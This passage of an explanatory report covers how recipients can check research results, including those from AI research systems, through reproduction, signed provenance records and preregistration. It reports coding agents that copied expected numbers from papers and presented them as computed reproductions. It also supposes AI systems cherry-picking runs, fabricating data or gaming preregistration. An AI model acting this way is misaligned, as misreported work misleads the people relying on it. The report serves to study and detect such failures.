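In the second half of the project, the teams tested robustness by changing the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, such as adding control variables or dropping outliers. Of the estimates that had been statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction. The median effect was 99% of its published size, so the typical problem was a loss of precision rather than the disappearance of the effect. Only three studies lost all of their significant results. Significant estimates held up least often,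 just 45% of the time, when the teams changed how the study measured its outcome.

More experienced teams found lower robustness, perhaps because they knew where to look for weaknesses. If so, the 72% would have been lower if teams that experienced had checked every article. Analysts can also disagree about what counts as a reasonable change, which a later section covers.

### AI agents as checkers

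Rerunning someone else's code is tedious but has a clear target, which makes it a natural job for AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 2024 experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published article and find errors in its code. Some teams could not use AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they wished. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT did the work, and the researchers were not supposed to look at the article, code or data.

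| Team | Reproduced the results | Major coding errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. The experiment doesn't establish why, but it is a useful warning about relying on an assistant. Its estimate of what AI can do alone is now badly out of date, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, and these models often lost track of long files.

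More recent agents can install software, run scripts and fix crashes by themselves. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two of them 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Codex often failed because of a missing package or a file path from the author's computer, problems that Claude Code always fixed. When a single wrong answer counted as failing the whole paper, Claude Code passed 78.0% of the papers and Codex passed 35.8%.

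These percentages measure how well the agents reproduce results, not how reproducible the literature is. The benchmark contained only results that had come out the same in three manual runs, except for ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing.

The main danger of using agents as checkers appeared in the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer was to report that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents got all ten right without the published paper. When the researchers added the paper to the files, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper and report it as if they had calculated it. Claude Code's score means 11 wrong answers out of 30, from three runs of ten tasks, so the exact rate is uncertain. But this mistake is particularly bad because the agent reports a successful reproduction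 when the rerun should have failed.

A good remedy is to hide the results but give the agent the methods, because withholding the whole paper would also remove useful information. With access to the paper, both agents did slightly better on the benchmark as a whole, and the share of papers on which Codex failed to produce an answer fell from 27.0% to 5.6%.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote the analyses of 48 papers without being given the original code or results. For each paper, a language model extracted the methods and left out the findings. An agent then wrote the analysis using this description, the original data and copies of the tables with the numbers removed. The researchers checked which files the agents had opened and whether they had typed in any results instead of computing them. The checks were warranted because agents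 in early versions of the system could see the results and often copied them.

The best agent's coefficients had the same sign as the originals 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. But the best agents reproduced only a little over a fifth of tables almost exactly.

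A mismatch in this kind of test is ambiguous, because humans had already confirmed all 48 papers were reproducible from their code. The largest share of the differences came from papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly. One paper did not explain how its data coded political parties, so one agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly assumed 200. A recipient who finds a mismatch should compare the two programs before blaming either one. If the original code contains a bug, the rewrite has exposed an error that a rerun would have missed.

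AI has also become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of the known errors in a benchmark AI checkers could find. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, by July 2026, the best model found 99% in the part of the benchmark where each case had a single error. Research code can contain several errors at once, including kinds that no benchmark covers, so AI may not find 99% of the errors in it.

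At this level of skill, the hard part is deciding which discrepancies matter. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 packages from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. This rate is much higher than Brodeur's teams and Xu and Yang found because a checker that reads appendices as well as the main text has many more chances to find a mismatch, and one wrong digit in an appendix table is enough to flag an article. A recipient should ignore the raw count and ask whether each discrepancy affects the main claim.

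### Checks by journals and outside agencies

Someone else may already have rerun the analysis. Many leading economics journals employ a data editor, whose staff check that a package is complete, run the code and compare the output with the article. The *American Journal of Political Science* has paid the Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina to do this since 2015. A check costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, according to figures that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite. Data editors don't look for coding errors or try other analyses, which helps explain why the 110 articles still contained so many errors.

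Independent agencies offer a similar service. The French agency cascad, a nonprofit funded in part by the national research centre CNRS and the business school HEC Paris, runs an author's code and certifies that it produces the tables and figures in the manuscript. It can also do this for confidential data through a partnership with CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to them. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes the process as a formal test of whether the results follow from the code and the confidential data.

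CODECHECK relies on volunteers, and ZBW's *Codecheck* describes an exchange scheme in which researchers check each other's work. Authors whose code passes get a "Certificate of Executable Computation" with a permanent identifier. 4TU.ResearchData's *CODECHECK* states that the check does not cover scientific correctness or code quality.

These documents certify only the calculation, not the finding. They also depend on trust in a way that a Lean proof does not, because a reader without access to the confidential data has to rely on cascad's account of what happened. That may be reasonable, since cascad has no stake in the result. An AI company's statement that its own system's analysis reproduces deserves less weight. The recipient should ask who did the rerun, which version of the files they used, and whether they started from the raw data.

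## Showing where the data came from

A recipient who reruns an analysis from the raw data still has to find out where the data file came from. Provenance is the recorded history of data from the instrument or respondent to the published table. In most papers it amounts to a few sentences in the methods section, which an AI system can write whether or not anybody did the experiment. A much better record would be one that the instrument makes at the moment of measurement and that nobody can later edit unnoticed. The cryptography for this is decades old and protects every secure web page, but few laboratories use it.

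### How a tamper-evident record works

Suppose an AI research system reports that a new compound slows the growth of a bacterium. The system controls a plate reader, a machine that shines light through small wells of liquid to estimate how many bacteria are growing in them.

When a run ends, software in the reader computes a hash of the raw file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. But it doesn't show where the file came from. Jones (2024), in *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images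 in research*, points out that a forger can hash a fake file just as easily as a real one.

So the plate reader also signs the hash, using a secret number called a private key. Only the holder of the private key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Ideally the private key is stored in a chip that signs with it but never releases it, so neither the staff nor the AI system can copy it. The manufacturer or another trusted body publishes a certificate linking the public key to that plate reader. Without the certificate, the recipient couldn't tell whether the key belonged to a plate reader or to a script.

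The reader's clock may be wrong, or someone may have set it back, so the reader sends the signed hash, but not the data, to an outside timestamp authority. The authority adds the time and its own signature, which proves that the file existed by then, but not how long it had existed.

Finally, the reader enters the run number, hash, signature and timestamp in an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Many such logs use a Merkle tree. Software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing or removing any entry changes the root. With the tree, proving that an entry is in the log takes at most six other hashes for a log of 40 entries and about 20 for a log of a million.

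A laboratory could still alter an old entry and rebuild the whole tree, so someone outside the laboratory has to keep copies of earlier roots. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a log design for smart devices that adds receipts. If two devices interact and one later deletes its entry, the other can use its receipt to prove the entry existed. Secure hardware also has limits. In SealFS, a logging scheme described in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023), removing or shortening a record makes the check fail, but the guarantee covers only what the computer logged before an attacker took control.

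The recipient's software can then check five things:

1. The hash of the file matches the hash in the log.
2. The signature fits the public key, and a certificate that nobody has revoked links that key to the instrument named in the paper.
3. The timestamp is genuine and fits the paper's account of when the work took place.
4. The entry leads to the current root, and the current log still contains everything behind the earlier roots that outsiders hold.
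5. The run numbers have no gaps.

### Forty runs and twelve results

The paper on the compound reports 12 runs, but the log shows 40 for the same period. The recipient can ask about the other 28, and the AI system can't pass off altered files as the originals because the log already holds the hash of each original.

There may be a good answer. Some runs may have been calibrations or plates without bacteria, a power cut may have spoiled a few, and another project may have used the same reader. The raw files should show this, since a plate without bacteria looks quite different from one on which the compound failed.

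In the bad case, the system kept only the 12 best results from its 40 runs. Suppose the compound does nothing, so the effect measured in each run is random noise around zero. The best 12 runs will average about 1.1 standard deviations above zero, and the usual statistical test on those 12 will typically give a p-value far below 0.001. All 12 files would still be genuine and have valid signatures. A test on all 40 runs would produce a significant result only about one time in 20.

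Human researchers select results too. One senior scientist told Jones that the Western blot in a paper (an image showing which proteins are in a sample) is one that the laboratory "spent three months getting", not a typical one. A signature on that image would be valid, but it would take a log to show how many other blots the laboratory had made.

The same idea works for statistical tests. *STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) proposes a system in which a group of authorities, such as research institutions, helps certify every hypothesis test on a dataset and records it in an append-only ledger. An auditor can then see how many tests researchers ran before the one they reported. This would also work for AI systems, as long as they have no private copy of the data to test outside the ledger.

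### Audit trails in regulated laboratories

The pharmaceutical industry has had to keep records of this general kind since the 1990s. The US rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require an audit trail. According to eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, a computer must record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for inspectors. Inspectors want data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which they abbreviate as ALCOA.

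These rules apply to companies that keep records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as those from drug manufacturing and clinical trials. They don't cover most university research and wouldn't cover most findings from an AI research system. The section on audit trails doesn't require hashes or outside timestamps. The company runs its own trail and decides who has access to it, so an inspector has to trust those access controls. *Scrybe* (2021) proposes a stricter system for clinical trials, where the researcher signs a hash of each change to the data and a second party signs the block of entries that contains it.

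Part 11 is also a warning about cost. Companies complained that the rule would be expensive and do little for health. According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), the FDA announced in 2003 that it would not enforce several provisions for the time being, including the one on audit trails. Part 11 stayed in effect, and companies still had to meet the record-keeping requirements in other drug regulations.

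Outside regulated work, the nearest equivalent is the electronic laboratory notebook, which typically dates each entry and keeps earlier versions. RDMkit's *How to document and track your data provenance?* lists LabID, which combines a notebook with a system for managing samples and datasets. Linking these records is useful because a signed data file doesn't identify the sample it came from. But a person or an AI agent still fills in the notebook, and can fill it in wrongly.

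### Signed images

The best-known standard for signing images is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a file, with details such as which device made the file and how it was later edited. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives the standard's version as 2.4 and describes support for many media formats.

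The packet is easy to lose. *Research Integrity, Content Provenance, and C2PA* (The Scholarly Kitchen, March 2025) invited readers to inspect the credentials on its own illustration, then had to add a note that the website's software had stripped them out. A forger can also photograph a fake image and present the photograph as an original.

Signing devices can also have flaws. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He disguised the picture as a raw photograph and fed it in through the multiple-exposure mode, so he didn't have to steal the camera's key. Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued, but the available checking tools still accepted the image because they didn't look for revoked certificates by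 default.

Few laboratory instruments sign their data yet. Cytiva makes gel and blot scanners that sign their images, and it offers free software to check them, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tackling Science’s Nasty Photoshop Problem* (2025). Both the signing system and the software are proprietary. A representative of a microscope company told Jones that 10 or 15 years of community initiatives had produced no standards, and that the company wanted clear guidelines before it invested.

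STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, funded Jones's report and then planned a pilot. It was still preparing the pilot in April 2026, according to slides by van Rossum (2026), *Trust and Integrity*. A researcher would upload an image to a secure repository, the repository would sign it, and an editor would compare the signed image with the figure in the manuscript. This would catch someone who retouched the image after uploading it, but it would be weaker than signing at the instrument because the repository would also sign an AI-generated image.

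### Signed analyses

TRACE (Transparency Certified) applies signatures to the step from data to published table. The author's code runs on a computer system controlled by an organisation such as a university or data centre. *TROV* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system records a hash of every file before and after the run, notes the conditions it enforced, and signs the whole record. A timestamp authority then signs the signature.

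The record also has to include support for the claims in it. For example, the claim that it lists all the input data could rest partly on the run having had no internet access, and the system's certificate then has to state that the system can cut off internet access. Readers can follow this reasoning without rerunning anything or seeing the data. If they later get permission to see the data, they can hash the file to check whether it is the one the author used.

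This would help most with confidential data. Vilhuber (2026) reports in *TRACE* that the American Economic Association's data editor assessed 384 papers in 2025. Of these, 62% used data with some restriction on access, and the editor's team obtained private access for 45% of those. So even the association's own checkers could not see all the data for about a third of the papers.

TRACE is in early use. Its reference system, SIVACOR, was live by June 2026, and central banks and the World Bank were building compatible systems. Vilhuber estimates that 20–40% of submissions to the association's journals could use it. SIVACOR's *Scalable Infrastructure for Validation of Computational Social Science Research* describes another use. A researcher first tests code on stand-in data, and the certified record gives the agency holding the real data evidence that the code will probably run there. TRACE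 could also record a commercial language model's output before the provider withdraws the model.

The signature covers only the process. As Vilhuber stresses, the organisation does not vouch that the analysis is correct, and the record can't show that the package is complete. An AI system could invent a dataset, submit it to SIVACOR and receive a valid record of the analysis.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

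With TRACE, a reader who can't see the data has to trust the organisation that ran the code. A zero-knowledge proof removes much of the need for that trust by showing that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the data.

*CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system for clinical studies around a modified Merkle tree. Each leaf combines a participant's record with a secret random number called a salt. Without the salt, an outsider could hash every plausible combination of age and test result until one matched. An ordinary Merkle tree only hashes as it joins its branches, but this one also does part of the statistical calculation at each join. The root is a hash of the final result. At every step, the system produces a short proof that it followed the rules, which anyone can check.

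Participants can also find out whether the study used their records. The tree has a position for every possible hash, so a participant can get proof that their position is occupied if the study used their data, or empty if it did not.

The calculation takes far more computing than usual. Shahid and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the spread of values in two groups, on simulated genetic data for 24 people. An ordinary computer runs this test in a fraction of a second, but preparing the proof took about 48 minutes on a 16-processor machine. The file needed to generate proofs was 13 gigabytes, while the file for checking them was only about 3 megabytes, so most of the burden falls on the researcher rather than the reader. The statistics were the same at every level of numerical precision the team tried.

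These are research prototypes, and 24 people is a very small study. Even a fast version would start from the records the researcher committed to the tree. Shahid and colleagues assume that those records come from an authenticated database of patients. If the researcher made up the patients, the proof will still correctly show that their records produce the stated result.

### Surveys and human judgements

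No instrument can sign the data in a survey, or in a study where people read interviews and sort them into categories. The best available substitute is a detailed statement of who did what.

AsCollected, a website for making statements about where data came from, opened in October 2025, according to the Wharton Credibility Lab's *Making Open Research Easy*. It produces two short tables. One lists who obtained, cleaned and analysed the data, who inspected the code and who has copies. The other gives when, where and how the researchers got the data. For private data, researchers may be asked to state the provider, the access restrictions and how the data arrived, according to INFORMS's *AsCollected.org Author Instructions*.

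Management Science's *Code and Data Disclosure Policy* now requires authors to fill in an AsCollected disclosure when they submit a paper. Simonsohn, in *The Only Platform for Documenting Results Provenance in Science*, describes AsCollected as "still very much a trust system", but one that shows readers whom they are trusting and with what. Simonsohn argues that it would prevent some frauds, and offers several cases to consider, including the MIT preprint on AI and materials discovery. A fraudster can still lie on the form, but a specific lie, such as the name of a company and the date it sent the data, is much easier to check than a vague sentence in a methods section. The form also gives coauthors, who are often the first victims of a fraud, an excuse to ask awkward questions.

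If an AI system submits survey data, the recipient should look for a record kept by someone outside the system. In the memory study, the survey website that supplied the volunteers would have a record of how many it recruited and paid. The recipient can ask for that record by email, and the AI system can't change it by editing its own files. The record still may not show whether each volunteer was a person or a program.

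### What a signature leaves open

The plate reader's signature shows that this device recorded this signal, but not what was in the wells. Someone could have added disinfectant instead of the compound, and the reader would accurately measure and sign the result. A badly calibrated reader would sign wrong measurements. The experiment could also be poorly designed. If all the treated wells were at the edge of the plate, where conditions often differ from those in the middle, their position could explain the whole effect.

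A complete log from one instrument also does not rule out runs on others. A laboratory with four readers could run the experiment on all of them and hand over only the log with the best results. Runs on an old machine that keeps no log would leave no record. The recipient can ask for the logs of every suitable instrument in the laboratory, but has to trust the laboratory's count of them.

Many instruments can't sign their data. Jones mentions ones that researchers build themselves, analogue ones read by eye, and older machines that will stay in use for years. If journals required signatures, poorer institutions might be unable to publish.

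### Whether the records are worth the trouble

Hashing and signing data takes almost no compute. The expense is in replacing instruments, agreeing on standards and running the bodies that issue certificates, and the people who pay for these may benefit little. Adoption is much easier for an AI research system that already controls its instruments through software.

Good records can also save honest researchers time. *TRACEs* (Anderson and Deelman, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, stores the history of each data file alongside the file. Anderson and Deelman used it on a workflow that looks for genetic variants in *E. coli*, where the number of variants had differed 200-fold between runs. Using the stored history, they traced the difference to the input sequencing data without rerunning the workflow.

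A laboratory can publish hashes of its data while keeping the data confidential. *GovernR* (2023) uses this approach to prove to outsiders when confidential research data reached a repository and that they haven't changed since, although its description notes that hashing very large files can take a lot of computing. The log may also be sensitive, since it reveals when people work and how often their experiments fail. A laboratory can publish only the root and show the entries to a reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential.

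Despite these costs, signed records would make a good deal of fraud harder. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, the US Office of Research Integrity reported that 68% of the cases it opened in 2007 and 2008 concerned image manipulation. Anyone could detect retouching by comparing the published figure with a signed original. A forger now needs only a script to fabricate data, but with signed records they would also need a real instrument and something for it to measure. Selective reporting is probably much more common than outright fabrication, and a complete log is more useful for detecting it than signatures on the files researchers chose to report.

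For now, a missing signature is very weak evidence against the data. The Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* suggests viewing data without a verifiable credential sceptically and examining them further. That would be sensible if most instruments could sign their data, but in 2026 it would cast suspicion on nearly every honest laboratory. A missing log is stronger evidence when the finding comes from an AI system that ran the instruments itself, because that system could easily have kept one.

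## Reading a preregistration

A complete instrument log shows how many times an AI system measured something, but not how many analyses it tried before one gave a good result. Preregistration addresses that problem by having the researcher file the hypothesis and analysis plan in advance with an independent registry, which freezes the text. Doctors adopted the practice early. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US registry of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychologists and other social scientists followed after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

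### Why the number of tests matters

If a treatment does nothing, a test of it still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty tests, it is about 64%. In the memory study, an AI system could test recall, recognition and reaction time, test each again for men, women and people over 40, and report only a test that gave a p-value below 0.05.

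Tests on a single dataset are rarely independent. People who recall many words also tend to recognise many, so if chance puts people with better memories in the course group, both tests will tend to favour the course. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. If every pair of the ten test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, that chance falls from 40% to about 29%. Five significant results from one dataset may also all come from the same chance difference between the groups.

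A reader who knows that a study ran ten tests can require a p-value below 0.005, which is 0.05 divided by ten. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less however the tests are correlated, though it is stricter than necessary when they overlap a lot. The correction requires knowing the number of tests, which papers often leave out.

Even a researcher who runs only one test can have this problem. Someone who looks at the scores before deciding whom to exclude might have decided differently if the scores had been different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. It can happen without dishonesty and without the researcher noticing.

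### Comparing the plan with the paper

Suppose the AI system had filed a plan for the memory study. The recipient first checks that the link leads to a frozen document that predates the data. Then they compare the plan with the paper line by line.

| Item | Plan | Paper | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The course improves memory after four weeks | Same | None |
| Sample | Recruit 105 adults, then stop | 100 adults | Undisclosed |
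| Exclusions | Keep everyone who takes the final test | Drops five people who stopped attending | Undisclosed |
| Outcome | Recall and recognition scores | Recall only | Undisclosed |
| Model | Compare averages, adjusting for age | No adjustment; a footnote explains that the survey website did not supply ages | Disclosed |
| Decision rule | p below 0.025 on either test | p below 0.05 | Undisclosed |

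The plan set a stricter threshold to allow for two tests, and the paper's p-value of 0.048 doesn't meet it. With the five people put back in, the p-value is 0.12. So the study the system planned did not find a significant effect on recall, and the recipient still has to ask what the result for recognition was.

Many deviations are harmless, and some improve a study. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) planned to have a second person check 10% of the 2,006 sports science articles they had coded. The first check turned up a few disagreements, so they checked all the articles and reported the change. A deviation is a concern if it could have helped the researchers get the result they wanted. Often the recipient can test this directly by running the registered analysis on the data in the evidence package.

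The comparison only works if the plan is specific enough for a departure to show. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) scored plans on how much freedom they left the researcher. On outliers (unusually extreme values), a plan got 0 points if it didn't mention them, 1 if it vaguely promised to remove them, 2 if it defined an outlier exactly and stated what would happen to it, and 3 if it also ruled out every other method. A form with 26 detailed questions left less freedom than a form that gave little guidance (53 plans each), but neither removed all of it. When two coders separately counted the hypotheses in the same plan, they agreed only 14% of the time, which is a serious problem for a recipient who wants to know how many tests to allow for.

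### How closely researchers follow their plans

Papers often depart from their preregistered plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that earned a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* from early 2015 to late 2017. It excluded 11 of the articles' 38 plans, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing. In 24 of the remaining 27 studies (89%), it found at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

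These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology, and the count includes small discrepancies as well as large ones. The raters gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague. In one disclosed case, the authors planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and reported the error.

Changes to the hypothesis are harder to excuse. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that came from them. About 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of one. Bennett and colleagues found 134 preregistered sports science papers from 2024 that stated a hypothesis. For 93 of them (69%), the registration contained no hypothesis or a different one.

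Later and larger samples of psychology papers haven't shown much improvement. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) checked 300 studies and again found many undisclosed deviations and plans without enough detail. It found no sign that newer plans were better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of a small sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every deviation.

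Some authors may not disclose deviations from their preregistered plans because disclosure can count against them. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 17% of researchers who had preregistered a study reported that departing from a plan had damaged the study's credibility. A recipient who marks down a paper for every deviation it discloses gives authors, and whoever trains AI systems to write papers, a reason to hide deviations.

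### Registered reports

A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. The journal sends the study plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. A success rate of 96% is hard to believe, since even researchers whose hypotheses were all true would miss many real effects with samples of the usual size. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives in registered reports plausibly explain much of the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt,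 which would widen the gap.

Simply filing a plan seems to do much less. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no plan. They found no clear difference in how often results were significant or in effect size, although the preregistered studies had larger samples (about 960 people on average, against 537). In Bennett's sports science sample, results fully supported the hypothesis in about 45% of preregistered papers and 57% of the others.

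Nobody randomly assigned these studies to one format or the other, so the comparisons are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that outside review and a promise to publish matter more than the date on the plan. Someone who commissions work from an AI system can get both without a journal by approving the plan and analysis code before the system collects data and requiring a report whatever the outcome.

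### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They reported that 16 new findings had replicated well, and they credited rigorous practices such as large samples and preregistration. One co-author was the head of the Center for Open Science, which runs one of the main registries. The team wrote that they had preregistered all their analyses and gave a link.

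In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes checking a paper's preregistration and finding two plans. The 2018 plan set out an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and the 2019 plan listed exploratory analyses that weren't in the paper. Neither seemed to describe the main analysis, which the authors had added to the project about a year later.

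According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer's critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the project's registered hypothesis concerned a "decline effect", the idea that merely studying a phenomenon could make it shrink. The data didn't support that hypothesis, and the project team moved most of those results to the supplement. The published paper was instead about replicability, which the plans had not defined.

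The missing definition mattered because the paper measured replicability in an unusual way. It counted a replication as a success if the result was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not it agreed with the original study. It also included laboratories' replications of their own findings. The authors may have had good reasons for these choices, but without a plan nobody could tell whether they made them before or after seeing which ones gave a high rate.

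The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica Hullman's post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, whose reasons include "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data." Hullman had reviewed the case for the journal and thought the decision was clearly right. Gelman commented under the post that a great many published papers have similar faults and journals hardly ever retract them.

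The retraction shows that a link to a registration is weak evidence of preregistration until someone opens it. The documents behind this link were real and public, and the first dated from five years before the paper, but they were plans for another study. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that rigorous methods are useless.

### What the date leaves open

A registry's timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the researchers had yet to see the data. PCI RR, a platform that reviews registered reports, accepts studies from researchers who have already downloaded the data, provided they certify that they haven't looked at any of it, and the platform has to take their word for this.

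The registration date doesn't show how many other plans the same researchers filed. Some registries let researchers keep plans private, so a search may miss the ones that failed. A fabricated dataset can also match its preregistration perfectly, because the forger knows what the plan requires.

A plan can also be precise, public and faithfully followed, and still test the wrong thing. In 2020 the psychologist Aba Szollosi and colleagues asked whether preregistration was worthwhile, and their main objection was close to this one. They argued that psychology's deeper problem is weak theory. If a theory firmly implies a prediction, registering it beforehand adds little. If the theory is loose enough to produce several predictions, registering one of them only records a guess, and a successful guess tells us little about the theory. They also worried that readers would take a registration as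 a sign of quality.

The Protzko case supports that last worry. But defenders of preregistration can accept most of this and reply that it was only ever meant to address one problem. As Gelman wrote about the retraction, preregistration can't turn bad science into good science, but it makes it harder to get apparently strong results from bad science, and so gives people less reason to run sloppy studies. The objection also depends on readers being able to tell which predictions a theory firmly implies. That is difficult in psychology, and more so when an AI system can write a convincing theoretical argument for any result after the fact. In the memory study, no theory determines whether to keep the five people who stopped attending, but researchers can settle that with one sentence in the plan.

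### When an AI system files the plan

With human researchers, a registration's date is informative partly because collecting data takes time. If a team files a plan in March and interviews 2,000 people in June, it probably wrote the plan without knowing the results. An AI system that already has a dataset can try hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, choose the best one and register it that evening. The registration will then be genuine, and the paper will follow it exactly.

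An AI system can also file plans in bulk. If it registers 1,000 hypotheses about effects that don't exist and tests each at the 0.05 level, about 50 will give a significant result by chance. Each of the 50 papers can then cite a plan that predates the data. Searching the registry for similar plans would expose this, but only if the registry makes all of them public and links them to whoever runs the system.

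Vaccaro discusses experiments in which AI agents replace human volunteers. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when such an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because the expense of recruiting people used to limit how much anyone could search for a result. Horton's side has a point, since a sceptic can also rerun the experiment for a dollar, and fresh runs will expose a result that was pure luck. But if the researcher picked one prompt from fifteen because it happened to produce the effect, that prompt will keep producing it in fresh runs, even though the general claim about how AI models behave may be false.

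Vaccaro's template addresses exploration before registration by having researchers report how many prompts and models they tried and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis. They also report the exact prompts and model versions, and their rules for what to do when a model refuses to answer. Researchers can lie about their earlier trials, but with an AI research system, the recipient can compare the answers with the full log of runs. Adoption has barely begun, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that publication venues for AI research don't require preregistration.

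*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central registry for hypotheses that AI systems generate. A system would submit each hypothesis in machine-readable form before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Developers could build this step into the software, so that skipping it would have to be deliberate. The registry would also record failed ideas, which journals rarely publish and which could help train later systems. Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to agree and comply would be hard.

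The registry as proposed would reveal bulk filing, but it would not stop a system from looking at the data before filing a plan. Somebody else has to hold the data to prevent that. A survey organisation could release a random half of its responses for exploration and keep the other half until the system registers a plan and the code to carry it out. Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Halving the memory study's sample would cut its chance of detecting a real 4-point effect from about a half to just over a quarter. The held-back half also works properly only once, because a system that has seen the results can use them in its next plan. The organisation would therefore need to record who had received what and stop one developer from applying under several names. The registry would have to require a result for every plan, including abandoned ones.

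New experiments are easier to check because the data don't exist yet. If a robotic laboratory's instruments keep a signed log, the recipient can check that the first run came after the registration. Old public datasets are the hardest case. Nobody can withhold the US health survey data used in the vitamin D experiment, and a language model may have learned what the data contain from published papers before it opens the file. A convincing preregistered test would need data from people the survey has not yet interviewed.

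## Testing whether other reasonable analyses agree

A preregistered plan shows which analysis the researchers meant to run, but not what they would have found with a different one. If the memory study's plan had said to leave out people who stopped attending, the paper could have followed the plan and its result would still have depended on that choice. Researchers have two main ways to test whether a finding is robust to such choices. In a multiverse analysis, one team runs every combination of a set of reasonable choices. In a many-analysts study, several analysts each independently choose and run one analysis.

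### Running every combination

The recipient sets up a multiverse analysis for the memory study by listing the decisions on which competent analysts could differ and the options for each.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| The five people who stopped attending | Keep all; keep those who got halfway; drop all |
| Memory score | Recall; recognition; average of the two |
| Extreme scores | Keep; drop; replace with the nearest ordinary score |
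| Adjustment | None; schooling; schooling and sex |
| People who took the final test late | Keep; drop; adjust for the delay |

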